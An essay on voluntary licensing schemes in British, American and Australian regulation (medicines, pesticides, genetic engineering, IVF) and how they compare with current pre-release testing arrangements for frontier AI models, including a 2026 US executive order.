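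The companies seem to have kept their promise. The committee said in its annual report for 1965 that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it, because manufacturers had co-operated. Kenneth Robinson, the Labour minister of health, quoted this to the Commons in 1968, according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. In a speech of nearly fifty minutes, he named no company that had defied the committee. A minister asking for legal powers had good reason to mention one, so his silence is fair evidence that there had been no serious defiance. He also didn't say how many drugs the committee had turned down, so it is hard to tell how strict a body the companies were obeying.

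### Why drug companies complied

A company needed doctors to run clinical trials and prescribe its drugs, and the medical profession had also promised to co-operate with the committee. The National Health Service paid for most prescriptions, so a company that ignored the committee would have been defying the ministers who ran its largest customer. Ministers may not have needed to threaten to stop buying from such a company, and there is no good evidence that they ever did.

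Thalidomide had also shown that a harmful drug could damage a company's reputation. Families were suing the British distributor throughout the committee's early years, and a company that sold a drug against official advice would have been in a much worse position in court. Companies therefore had both legal and reputational reasons to cooperate with the committee, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

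Complying was also fairly easy. Robinson described easy contact between the committee's staff and the companies, without the delays that fixed procedural stages tend to cause. In terms of the earlier compliance condition, complying burdened drug companies little, and they stood to lose a lot themselves if caught breaking the rules. Companies expected a law throughout, but the threat was slower paperwork rather than a ban.

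### The Medicines Act 1968

Robinson argued that the safeguards should be permanent, as the committee had also asked. He could not argue that the voluntary scheme had failed. Under the Act, a company needed a certificate before a clinical trial and a product licence before sale. Manufacturers and wholesalers needed their own licences. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the Act also required drugs to be assessed for efficacy as well as safety.

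The efficacy test was deliberately modest. Robinson explained that a drug did not have to work better than its rivals, and that the authority would weigh its benefits against its dangers. A valuable drug for a deadly disease could get a licence despite serious side effects that might rule out an effective remedy for a trivial complaint. The authority could not refuse a licence because of a drug's price.

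Most of the new procedure protected applicants. Ministers, as the licensing authority, had to consult an expert committee before refusing a licence on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. The committee had to hear the applicant before advising against a licence. The applicant then had 28 days to ask a new Medicines Commission for a review and, as a last step, could challenge the legality of a refusal in the High Court. Robinson hoped that companies would hardly ever use these rights and that officials would keep settling matters informally. To make this easier, he planned to merge the expert committees' staff with the licensing staff.

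He also told MPs that the Bill would have been "a less good Bill" without four years of the committee's experience. Even allowing for a minister's wish to praise his own bill, this is more direct evidence of the committee's influence than any evidence that the VLA shaped the 1990 Act. He drew a lesson about flexible administration rather than any particular rule.

Maurice Macmillan, replying for the Conservatives, pointed out that the minister's intentions were reassuring, but Parliament was passing the words of the Bill, and courts and later ministers would decide what those words allowed. He also thought the Bill was reversing some procedures that had worked well. In 1970 The Spectator was still arguing that politicians were about to spoil something the British did more cheaply and efficiently than anyone else.

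The Act took effect in 1971 and applied only to new drugs. Thousands of older drugs stayed in use without review, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. In response to a European directive, a committee began reviewing the older drugs in 1975 and finished in 1990. The Dunlop Committee's voluntary scheme had also vetted only new drugs before sale, so the Act kept a gap the scheme had left, much as the 1990 Act did with GIFT.

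Some people wanted the voluntary scheme back. Hartley and Maynard (1982), who estimated the costs of the Medicines Act, discussed returning to one. Their publisher, the Office of Health Economics, said that the Dunlop scheme had operated effectively. The drug industry's association had founded the Office, and the industry's fondness for the scheme could mean that the committee was efficient or undemanding.

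### How pesticide clearance worked

Between 1946 and 1950, seven British farm workers died after spraying a weedkiller called DNOC. *Participation in the Development of UK Regulatory Policy for Pesticides* (Russell, 1992), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials and companies, describes the controls that followed. A 1952 Act dealt with protective clothing. In 1953, a government working party found that a company could still sell a pesticide without telling any official. It proposed that companies notify the government of new products and supply toxicity data. After a two-year trial, the government and the trade formally adopted a two-page "gentleman's agreement" in 1957, which became the Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme.

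A company that wanted clearance sent officials details of a product's chemistry, how it worked, how long it persisted and what it broke down into. A scientific subcommittee examined the data, partly by comparing the product with related compounds, and reported to the Advisory Committee on Pesticides. It could advise that the product was too hazardous, or recommend provisional clearance while the company ran more field tests. Once officials were satisfied that people could use the product safely with stated precautions, they cleared it and agreed the wording of the label. They could review a clearance if new evidence appeared.

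This was effectively voluntary licensing, but the data and the committees' proceedings were confidential, so outsiders could not judge a decision or find out how often approval was refused. The scheme covered only agricultural products until the mid-1970s, according to *The real organic revolution*, a history from the crop protection body BCPC.

A separate voluntary scheme, dating from 1942, assessed whether products worked. Its annual list of approved products was farmers' main source of advice. Later, a product needed safety clearance to be listed, which gave companies a commercial reason to seek clearance.

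### Makers and distributors as enforcers

Trade associations made notification a condition of membership, but merchants could still sell uncleared products from elsewhere. In 1976 the government asked the industry to regulate its own supply chain, and two years later manufacturers, merchants and spraying contractors set up BASIS, a registration scheme for distributors. Registered distributors promised to handle only cleared products and not to supply any distributor outside the scheme. From January 1979, members of the British Agrochemicals Association, the manufacturers' trade body, promised to sell only to registered distributors. These manufacturers accounted for over 95 per cent of British pesticide sales, so a merchant who lost his registration lost access to nearly all of his supply.

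In an invented example, a merchant earns £100,000 a year from cleared products and could earn another £20,000 from cheap uncleared ones. A six-month suspension would cost him £50,000. Even with a 50% chance of being caught, his expected loss is £25,000, which is more than he would gain, so he does better to obey. If the makers can no longer cut him off, he gains £20,000 by disobeying and risks very little. The VLA never had such a penalty, because nobody stopped selling equipment to a clinic that lost its licence.

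Makers had their own reason to enforce the scheme. Russell points out that cheap foreign imports could not compete on price as long as everyone in the trade handled only cleared products. The rule meant to protect the public therefore also protected the makers' prices.

### Why the scheme lasted

The scheme survived for 29 years partly because manufacturers' interest in a law rose and fell with foreign competition. In the early 1960s, conservationists were attacking persistent insecticides such as dieldrin, and firms outside the manufacturers' association were profiting from imports and undercutting its members. The association found it hard to discipline its members under these conditions and wanted the government to take over enforcement. By 1964 the minister of agriculture was telling Parliament that manufacturers advocated legislation.

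The government's advisory committee agreed in 1967 and recommended compulsory licensing, because a voluntary scheme could not keep out uncleared imports. Officials had drafted a bill by 1968. In 1971 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, called mandatory control desirable and said it "will in the end be inevitable".

The next year the government abandoned the bill, with the Royal Commission's agreement. Imports had become few and unimportant, and companies had co-operated in phasing out some uses of the persistent insecticides. A new Conservative government had little interest in regulating. Russell suggests that the Medicines Act may also have counted against the bill, by showing ministers how rigid a statutory scheme could be.

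Official arguments also shifted to suit the policy. Russell compared the reasons the government and its advisers gave at each stage. When they wanted a law in 1967, they expected it to cost more and to control hazards better. By 1979, when they did not want one, they still expected the extra cost but no improvement in safety, although the evidence about pesticides had probably changed less than the politics.

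When complaints about uncleared imports returned in the mid-1970s, the government responded with BASIS, which Russell describes as an attempt to avoid legislation, and which worked for a few years. In 1979 the Royal Commission judged that the loophole over imports had been more theoretical than real, and that the case for compulsory control was not strong enough to justify disturbing a working system. But it wanted ministers to take reserve powers, a form of statutory backstop, in case circumstances changed. Circumstances had already changed by the time the government rejected this proposal in 1983.

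### Imports and competition law

By the summer of 1981, the same pesticides were noticeably cheaper on the Continent than in Britain, and brokers and farmers began importing them. Many were re-imported British products, but officials treated each one as new and refused to use the safety data they already held, because they regarded the data as the original maker's property. An importer had to buy permission to use the data or repeat the tests. Some makers reportedly denied that the imported products were theirs, or altered batch numbers and small details of the formula so that nobody could prove the products were identical.

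The imports carried some risk because a label in a foreign language, or one with instructions meant for other conditions, could mislead users. An accurate English label would have removed most of that risk. Keeping out a chemical that officials had already judged safe did much more to protect manufacturers' prices than to protect public health.

BASIS made 42 visits to look for uncleared stock. In December 1982 it suspended five firms for 90 to 180 days and asked manufacturers not to supply them. The firms complained to the European authorities that this broke free trade rules.

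The European Commission, which enforces competition law in what is now the European Union, was already investigating. Article 85 of the Treaty of Rome prohibited agreements between companies that restricted competition and could affect trade between member states. BASIS had asked for an exemption in June 1982, and Commission officials inspected its files that December. In February 1983 the Commission formally objected to the makers' agreements. The association learned that continuing to police the industry through BASIS could bring fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover, or as much as £700 million for a company the size of ICI, the largest British chemical maker. Britain's Office of Fair Trading had decided that domestic competition law did not apply to BASIS.

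The Commission's second objection was that the government, by refusing to use existing data for identical products, restricted trade more than was necessary to protect health.

The makers' association told its members to stop acting against firms that broke the rules, and about 50 companies left BASIS. One official told Russell that the government could have fended off the Commission, but that the Commission "had got the industry rattled". The Commission had removed the only penalty that made distributors comply. The association then pressed ministers for a law, although the Commission had not demanded one.

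Multinational makers, which already dealt with statutory registration in countries such as the United States, mostly favoured a law. Makers that sold only in Britain mostly opposed one because they expected officials to use their data to register cheaper imports.

In early May 1984 a junior agriculture minister was still saying that the voluntary pesticide scheme had served the nation well. Eight days later the minister of agriculture, Michael Jopling, announced that the government would give pesticide controls statutory force "as soon as practicable" (Hansard (1984)). When Lord Belstead introduced the Bill in the Lords that November, he praised the scheme's safety record over 27 years. But he said distributors had been caught between their agreement with the makers and customers who wanted cheaper foreign products, which was "not really tenable" (Hansard (1984)).

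### Secrecy and the 1985 Act

Public criticism of secrecy did more to shape the scheme's replacement than to end the scheme. The Royal Commission asked for more openness in 1979, and the government replied four years later that companies would not hand over full data without a guarantee of confidentiality. In October 1984, with a bill on the way, Jopling conceded that the procedures "have done good only by stealth" and lacked public credibility as a result. He promised to release more information. Officials had already begun writing fuller scientific evaluations of each product, which they later disclosed.

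Environmental concern mattered more. By Russell's account, imports and the Commission forced ministers to act, but ministers might have settled for narrow regulations on supply. Civil servants who had studied the law concluded that it did not adequately protect the environment from pesticides, which gave the government a politically attractive reason for a full Act.

| | Medicines Act 1968 | Food and Environment Protection Act 1985 |
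|---|---|---|
| Kept from the voluntary scheme | Review by independent experts before trials and before sale; informal dealings with companies | Official clearance before sale; the advisory committee |
| Added | Licences for products, makers and wholesalers; efficacy test; appeals; penalties | Legal control of imports, sale and use; efficacy test for every product; residue limits; fees |
| In force | 1971 | October 1986, with some rules delayed until January 1988 |

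The largest change for pesticides was control over their use. Under the voluntary scheme, safety depended on whether a farmer followed the label. From October 1986, a minister told MPs, anyone spraying had to use approved products, take reasonable precautions to protect people and the environment, and be competent to do the work (Hansard, 1988). The *Food and Environment Protection Act 1985*, as later amended, also specifically mentions information that companies had supplied under the two voluntary schemes. The 1990 embryo Act does not similarly mention the VLA's records.

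### Why one scheme gave way sooner

A statute on medicines followed within eight years of the government's decision to try a voluntary scheme, while one on pesticides took nearly three decades. Ministers praised both schemes, so how well they worked does not explain the difference. Thalidomide had created public demand for a law on medicines, the government had promised one before the committee first met, and the committee asked for it. Pesticides had no comparable scandal, and nobody had said at the start that the scheme was temporary. Each time pressure for a law built up, the industry's co-operation or a new voluntary arrangement relieved it, a clear case of self-regulation pre-empting legislation.

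The two schemes also relied on different people to turn away unapproved products. Doctors had professional reasons to avoid an unapproved drug, and most of their patients were not paying its full price. Farmers paid for pesticides themselves and suffered little of the harm that an unsafe one might do to wildlife or to people eating their crops. They had good reason to buy uncleared imports, so manufacturers had to stop distributors from selling them, which meant competitors agreeing to boycott other firms. A health service can refuse to buy an unapproved drug without any such agreement.

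## When a voluntary scheme delays or replaces a statute

Self-regulation can pre-empt a law by removing the demand for one, as it did in Britain, where it held off a pesticide law for nearly three decades. Pre-emption can last a few years or be permanent, and it does not always harm the public.

### How restraint heads off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the effect by adapting the theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. In the model, the public takes the competitor's place. It could campaign for a law and win, but only at some cost. Firms deter it by restraining themselves, which makes the public better off. They do just enough that the added benefit of a law is no longer worth the cost of campaigning for it.

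In its simplest form, people campaign only if

$$H - V > K$$

where *H* is the harm a law would remove, *V* is the part of that harm that firms remove voluntarily, and *K* is the cost of winning the law.

In an invented example, a law would remove 100 units of harm, and winning it would take campaigners effort worth 30 units. If firms do nothing, a campaign leaves the public with a net gain of 70. If firms voluntarily remove 71 units, a law would add only 29, which is less than the effort of winning it, so nobody campaigns for one. The public gains 71, slightly more than from a campaign, and the firms avoid removing the other 29.

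Both sides benefit in this case only if the firms remove the 71 units and keep doing so. If they announce 71 and deliver 40, the public is 30 worse off than if it had campaigned. Standards can also slip once people stop campaigning, and starting a second campaign may cost more than finishing the first. The two industries that Héritier and Eckert studied had reached this stage.

The public also does worse when campaigning is expensive. If winning the law would cost 80, firms need to remove only 21 units to prevent a campaign. That is slightly better for the public than the net gain of 20 from paying 80 to remove 100, but much worse than a law that a government introduces without a campaign. Pre-emption is therefore most harmful when the victims are scattered or unaware of the harm, because they find it hardest to organise.

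Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases when membership rose. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation leads firms to restrain themselves, but not the further claim that their restraint prevents laws.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, tested that second claim in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek tougher rules, especially when every company in an industry joined. Firms may therefore need to do much less than the model implies to avoid tougher rules. But the experiments measured only how people responded to such programmes, and a legislature can fail to pass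 a law for many other reasons.

### American rules for genetic engineering

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, and some feared that an altered bacterium might start an epidemic. Scientists observed a moratorium that Paul Berg's group had requested, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on principles for resuming the work. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued detailed guidelines based on those principles. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and protective clothing.

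The guidelines were not law, but NIH enforced them through its grants. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) that if a university received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all of its projects in that field had to comply, whoever paid for them. Other federal agencies agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that used their own money did not have to comply.

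That gap was one reason members of Congress introduced many bills. In his memoir, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, counted twelve in the Congress of 1977–78. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that no existing law clearly covered all of the research, and the administration turned its proposals into a bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in April 1977. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, an early, modest bill drafted by Fredrickson's staff would have overridden local rules and made the federal ones temporary. It would have created a binding interim regime, unlike a voluntary scheme with no end date.

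None of the bills passed. Some members of Congress wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already passed its own ordinance in February 1977, and people disagreed over whether a federal law should stop cities from setting stricter rules. Scientists had paid little attention to the bills until February 1977, when NIH invited some of their leaders to read the proposed penalties. Scientists then lobbied hard against the bills.

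Meanwhile, the danger began to look smaller. Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. He wrote that legislators' enthusiasm cooled during 1977 and 1978.

This fits the model only in part. The first bill appeared about eight months after the guidelines, so the guidelines had not removed the demand for a law, and their failure to cover companies had added to it. *H*, the harm that people expected a law to prevent, changed most. If a law would prevent only 25 units of harm, nobody will spend 30 units to get it, even if firms do nothing.

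The guidelines probably still helped defeat the bills, because opponents could point to a system that was already working. Fredrickson also welcomed efforts to have regulators use their existing powers over companies, as a way of "exploring an alternative to a new law". He was not neutral, since he had argued throughout for guidelines that NIH could revise quickly.

### The voluntary route for companies

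After the bills failed, officials still had to decide what to do about industry. In May 1979 NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for making the guidelines compulsory for institutions that NIH did not fund. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, instead chose a voluntary procedure, which became Part VI of the guidelines in January 1980.

The procedure mattered most for manufacturing, because the guidelines set a limit of ten litres on cultures of altered organisms unless NIH approved an exception. By the Office of Technology Assessment's account, it worked roughly as follows:

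1. The company registered the project with its own biosafety committee and sent NIH an application with a copy of the registration.
2. Before the review, a government information officer could look at the papers. If the officer would not treat something as a trade secret, the company could withhold it.
3. The NIH advisory committee considered the application, in closed session if necessary, and assigned a containment level.
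4. The company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met that level. Members of the NIH committee might visit, but only to gather information.

The NIH scheme had most of the elements of voluntary licensing, including an application, published conditions and a decision by an outside body. Enforcement was its weakest part, because NIH could not penalize a company that broke the conditions. The committee also reviewed industrial applications for more than a year before it gained an expert in fermentation, the process companies were proposing to use. Some members stayed away from the closed sessions because they objected to secrecy.

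Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She argued that the committee was endorsing companies without having any authority over them. That endorsement could reassure the public more than it should have. But without the procedure, NIH would have known even less about what companies were doing, and firms new to the technique would have had nobody to tell them what containment they needed.

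The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the NIH guidelines. This is weak evidence that companies followed them, because NIH did little checking, but they did have reasons to. After an accident, a court would probably judge a company's conduct against the guidelines. Drug manufacturers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. Companies also wanted to avoid a statute, though the Office worried that newcomers would feel this pressure less because they had not lived through the years when a law seemed inevitable. The threat of legislation can therefore have less effect as new firms enter a field, even if older firms continue to behave well.

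The National Library of Medicine later gave a different explanation, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their powers to compel private laboratories to follow the guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment's version is more credible because it was written at the time and describes the agencies as still studying the risks and working out their policies.

Existing laws covered most of what companies wanted to sell. The FDA, for example, required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if it was identical to one already approved. The larger gaps concerned how companies made their products and whether they could release altered organisms into the environment.

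NIH relaxed its rules as fears subsided. By the end of 1980 an estimated 97 per cent of experiments needed no NIH approval. The guidelines eventually became binding on every institution with federal funding, according to the National Academies, while industry continued to apply them voluntarily. The version in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section headed "Voluntary Compliance", fourteen years after the company procedure began.

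The public seems to have lost little from the absence of a statute, mainly because the danger was smaller than people had feared. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of this research produced no accidental epidemic. A procedure with no penalties would have protected people poorly if a careless company had been working with a dangerous organism.

### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

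Britain started with a similar voluntary scheme but added a legal duty within two years. In August 1976 the government accepted a working party's proposal that laboratories should carry out experiments only with the knowledge and agreement of a central advisory group. The education secretary, Fred Mulley, told Parliament that the scheme would be "voluntary in the first instance" (Hansard, 1976). He also announced that officials would soon consult on regulations requiring laboratories to notify the group before starting an experiment.

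Ministers could make those regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act, without a new statute. The regulations took effect in 1978 and covered only laboratory work, according to Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*. Laboratories now had a legal duty to notify, but the group's safety advice was still not binding.

The government decided to abolish the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1984, so it never became a permanent licensing authority. By the early 1980s experts thought the hazards were real but smaller than they had feared. A committee of the Health and Safety Commission, the workplace safety regulator, took over, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*. British and American experts had both become less worried about the research, but Britain had already made notification compulsory. Its regulator later proposed also requiring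 permission for some experiments.

### Australian IVF clinics

Australian legislators built on a voluntary scheme for IVF clinics instead of replacing it. In 1987 the Fertility Society of Australia, a professional body, set up the Reproductive Technology Accreditation Committee to write standards for clinics and accredit those that met them. According to the *Rapid Review of Assisted Reproductive Technology and In Vitro Fertilisation Regulation* (Wallace, 2025), which Australia's health ministers commissioned, this was ahead of much of the rest of health care at the time.

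A federal Act of 2002 made accreditation compulsory for new clinics. By 2025 every state and territory except the Northern Territory also required clinics to register with a government regulator, and accreditation was a condition of registration. Clinics needed legal permission to operate, but a committee of their own society decided much of what they had to do to get it. In Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, the regulator could add only conditions consistent with the committee's.

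The arrangement had one clear success. In 2002 the committee's code recommended transferring a single embryo at a time to reduce multiple pregnancies. The British statutory regulator adopted such a policy only in 2007. Wallace found that Australian clinics largely followed the code, so a professional body can move faster than a statutory one when its members accept the rule.

The committee was much worse at checking on clinics. By 2025 it had seven members, unpaid or nearly so, and one administrative officer for the country's 100 clinics. Ninety-five of these were private, and a few large companies dominated the market. Clinics paid for their own annual audits and arranged them well in advance with one of two approved firms. Five auditors covered the whole country, and the same person often audited a clinic for many years.

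Only the committee's chair read the audit reports, which might contain commercial secrets. The other members approved licences without seeing the reports. The society's board, which included representatives of the clinics, appointed the chair and had to approve any change to the code. Wallace called this an overt conflict of interest.

The committee told Wallace that it had never refused or revoked a licence, but it also cited one withdrawal, in Western Australia, which a court overturned. Either way, it had never successfully closed a clinic in 38 years. It attributed this mainly to clinics fixing the problems that auditors found, but admitted that the fear that it could not afford to defend a refusal in court had also influenced its decisions. Clinics had more to lose from a refusal once accreditation became a legal requirement, but the committee had received neither the money nor the clear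 powers to issue one.

Twelve reviews and inquiries had examined aspects of Australian fertility treatment since 2014, and several had called for better accreditation and oversight. A report the society itself commissioned in 2024 said that the accreditation process no longer suited the industry and that the committee's lack of independence was a problem. Some states changed their own laws, but the national accreditation scheme stayed with the society.

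Then, in 2025, it emerged that two clinics owned by the same company had each transferred the wrong embryo. In the audits of 2023–24, the most common failing had been in "identification and traceability", the procedures for tracking which eggs, sperm and embryos belong to whom. The committee published only totals and named no clinics, so it is unclear whether auditors had found this failing at either of the two. A regulator or patient could not have used the totals to find a clinic with a problem.

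Health ministers asked for the review on 13 June 2025 and agreed to its main reforms on 12 September. They called industry-led accreditation "not adequate" in a statement reproduced in Page Provan's *Australian Health Ministers communique*. They chose the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care to take over accreditation. The Commission is an independent statutory body that already oversees hospital accreditation.

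The handover has been slow. Ministers first promised that the new requirements would be in place by January 2027, according to *Time to end self-regulation of the Australian fertility industry*, from the British charity Progress Educational Trust (PET). The *National Safety and Quality Assisted Reproductive Technology Service Standards* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, says the Commission will take over from the committee in December 2028.

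In late 2026 the old committee was still accrediting and auditing clinics, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assisted reproductive technology sector reforms*. A second consultation on the draft standards was due to close on 18 December, and testing was to start in January. States and territories will continue to issue licences. Victoria announced legislation in June 2026 to give its health department stronger powers, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Stronger Protections For Victorians Accessing IVF* (2026).

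Most Australian states had fertility laws, with Victoria's dating from 1984, and self-regulation delayed independent accreditation by making those laws look sufficient. In terms of the model, politicians overestimated *V*, the harm that the clinics' own scheme was preventing, until two serious mistakes made them revise the estimate. The old code will still have some influence because the Commission used it as a source for the new standards.

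### Britain's code for embryo models

A more recent British scheme covers stem-cell-based embryo models, which scientists grow to imitate the early development of an embryo. British law on embryo research does not cover these models because they are not legally embryos, so a laboratory can study one without the licence it would need for a real embryo.

In July 2024 the University of Cambridge's reproduction research centre and PET published the *SCBEM Code of Practice*, a voluntary code for research on stem cell-based embryo models. It provides for a dedicated committee to oversee every study (AZoLifeSciences, *New Guidelines Address Ethical Concerns of Stem Cell Embryo Research*, 2024), which makes it closer to voluntary licensing than an ordinary code of practice is. The chief executive of the HFEA said that the code "looks to fill this gap".

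Legislation had not followed by mid-2026. In June the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, was still reviewing the options for regulating embryo research and planned to publish its final report in the autumn. That review is mainly about the 14-day limit, which some scientists want to extend. If Parliament reopens the 1990 Act, the new law may cover embryo models partly because of the debate over that limit.

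After two years, it is too soon to call this pre-emption, since the VLA operated for six before a statute replaced it. PET describes the code as a foundation for a broader system of governance, and its sponsors want it reviewed regularly. But regular reviews can keep a voluntary code up to date indefinitely, which gives Parliament less reason to act.

### Why some schemes ended in a law

| Scheme | Disaster | Hostile bill | Early government commitment to legal controls | Result |
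|---|---|---|---|---|
| British embryo research and IVF (VLA) | No | Yes | Yes | Statutory regulator after 6 years |
| British medicines | Yes, before the scheme | No | Yes | Statute in force after 7 years |
| British pesticides | None comparable | No | No | Statutory controls after 29 years |
| British genetic engineering | No | No | Yes | Compulsory notification after 2 years |
| American genetic engineering | No | Yes, several | Yes, but Congress did not agree | No general statute; still voluntary for companies in 1994 |
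| Australian IVF accreditation | Yes, in 2025 | No | No | Independent accreditation due after 41 years |
| British embryo models | No | No | None apparent | No statute by mid-2026 |

In this small group of schemes, an early government commitment to legislate is the best predictor of a law. All three British schemes that soon led to legal controls had such a commitment. The American administration also backed a bill in 1977, but a president cannot make Congress pass one, whereas British ministers usually control the House of Commons. A government's promise to legislate is therefore much more reliable where it can count on a majority.

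However, the commitment may not be the underlying cause. Thalidomide made ministers want a medicines law in the first place, and hostility in Parliament gave them a reason to keep promising a law on embryos. Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, and schemes that quietly disappeared are less likely to have been documented.

Hostile bills had opposite effects in Britain and the United States. Enoch Powell's Bill threatened British embryo researchers with a ban, so a statute that licensed their work was clearly better for them. The American bills threatened biologists with licences and penalties, so the biologists were better off with no statute. Practitioners are more likely to support a law when the alternative is worse for them, as British pesticide makers did when cheap imports were undercutting their prices.

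A disaster can produce reform even after decades of delay, as it did in Australia, but somebody has to be harmed first. It also tends to direct attention to the kind of harm that just happened, when the scheme's most serious gap may be elsewhere.

None of the six older schemes appears to have had an end date fixed at the start, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a sunset date works. In principle, one could help by forcing ministers to make a decision even when nobody is campaigning. But ministers could simply renew the scheme, and governments miss their own deadlines, as when Australia's slipped from January 2027 to December 2028.

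Existing legal powers may matter as much as any of these. Britain could quickly require notification of genetic engineering because an existing Act let ministers make regulations, while American officials thought they needed a new law. Such powers reduce *K*, the cost of getting binding rules. If *K* falls from 30 to 5 in the earlier example, firms have to remove more than 95 of the 100 units of harm before a campaign stops being worthwhile.

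## Which frontier AI arrangements amount to licensing, and how voluntary they are

Governments and private evaluators now examine many frontier AI models before release, but no standing arrangement in the United States or Britain lets them formally refuse permission to release one. The American government can still stop a release by other means. In June 2026 it used export controls, a form of statutory licensing, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary review scheme.

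### Testing agreements and embedded evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

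The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published some reports on models, but officials told it to pause them while the government carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

A company with such an agreement gives CAISI a model to test and decides what to do about the findings, without applying for any approval. This is similar to the FDA's consultation on new crops, but unlike the FDA, which can act against unsafe food, CAISI has no power over an unsafe model.

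Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models without statutory power over developers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the Fable 5 model's safeguards before launch. Anthropic still decided for itself when to launch.

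Private evaluators have recently gained closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

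Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Their access is comparable, but bank examiners report to a regulator that can restrict the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a public "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open turning these steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The auditor reports to the company,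 which does not need the auditor's approval for a release.

### Executive Order 14409

The order was a response to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In early May officials were considering a plan to have the Pentagon test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A draft order from that month would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the order he signed on 2 June shortened the window to 30 days. Developers often release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could have taken up much of a model's time at the frontier.

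Section 3 of the White House order describes a scheme with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The benchmark comes with a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
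3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It does not say how long those partners should have the model before everyone else. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 30 would launch publicly 60 days after first handing the model over. The order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer can offer less.

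The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

Ropes & Gray pointed out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final determination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, which is a good reason to have it design the tests but a weaker reason to make it the only judge of the results.

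Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also says that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) alone to challenge an agency that required it to get approval.

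### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

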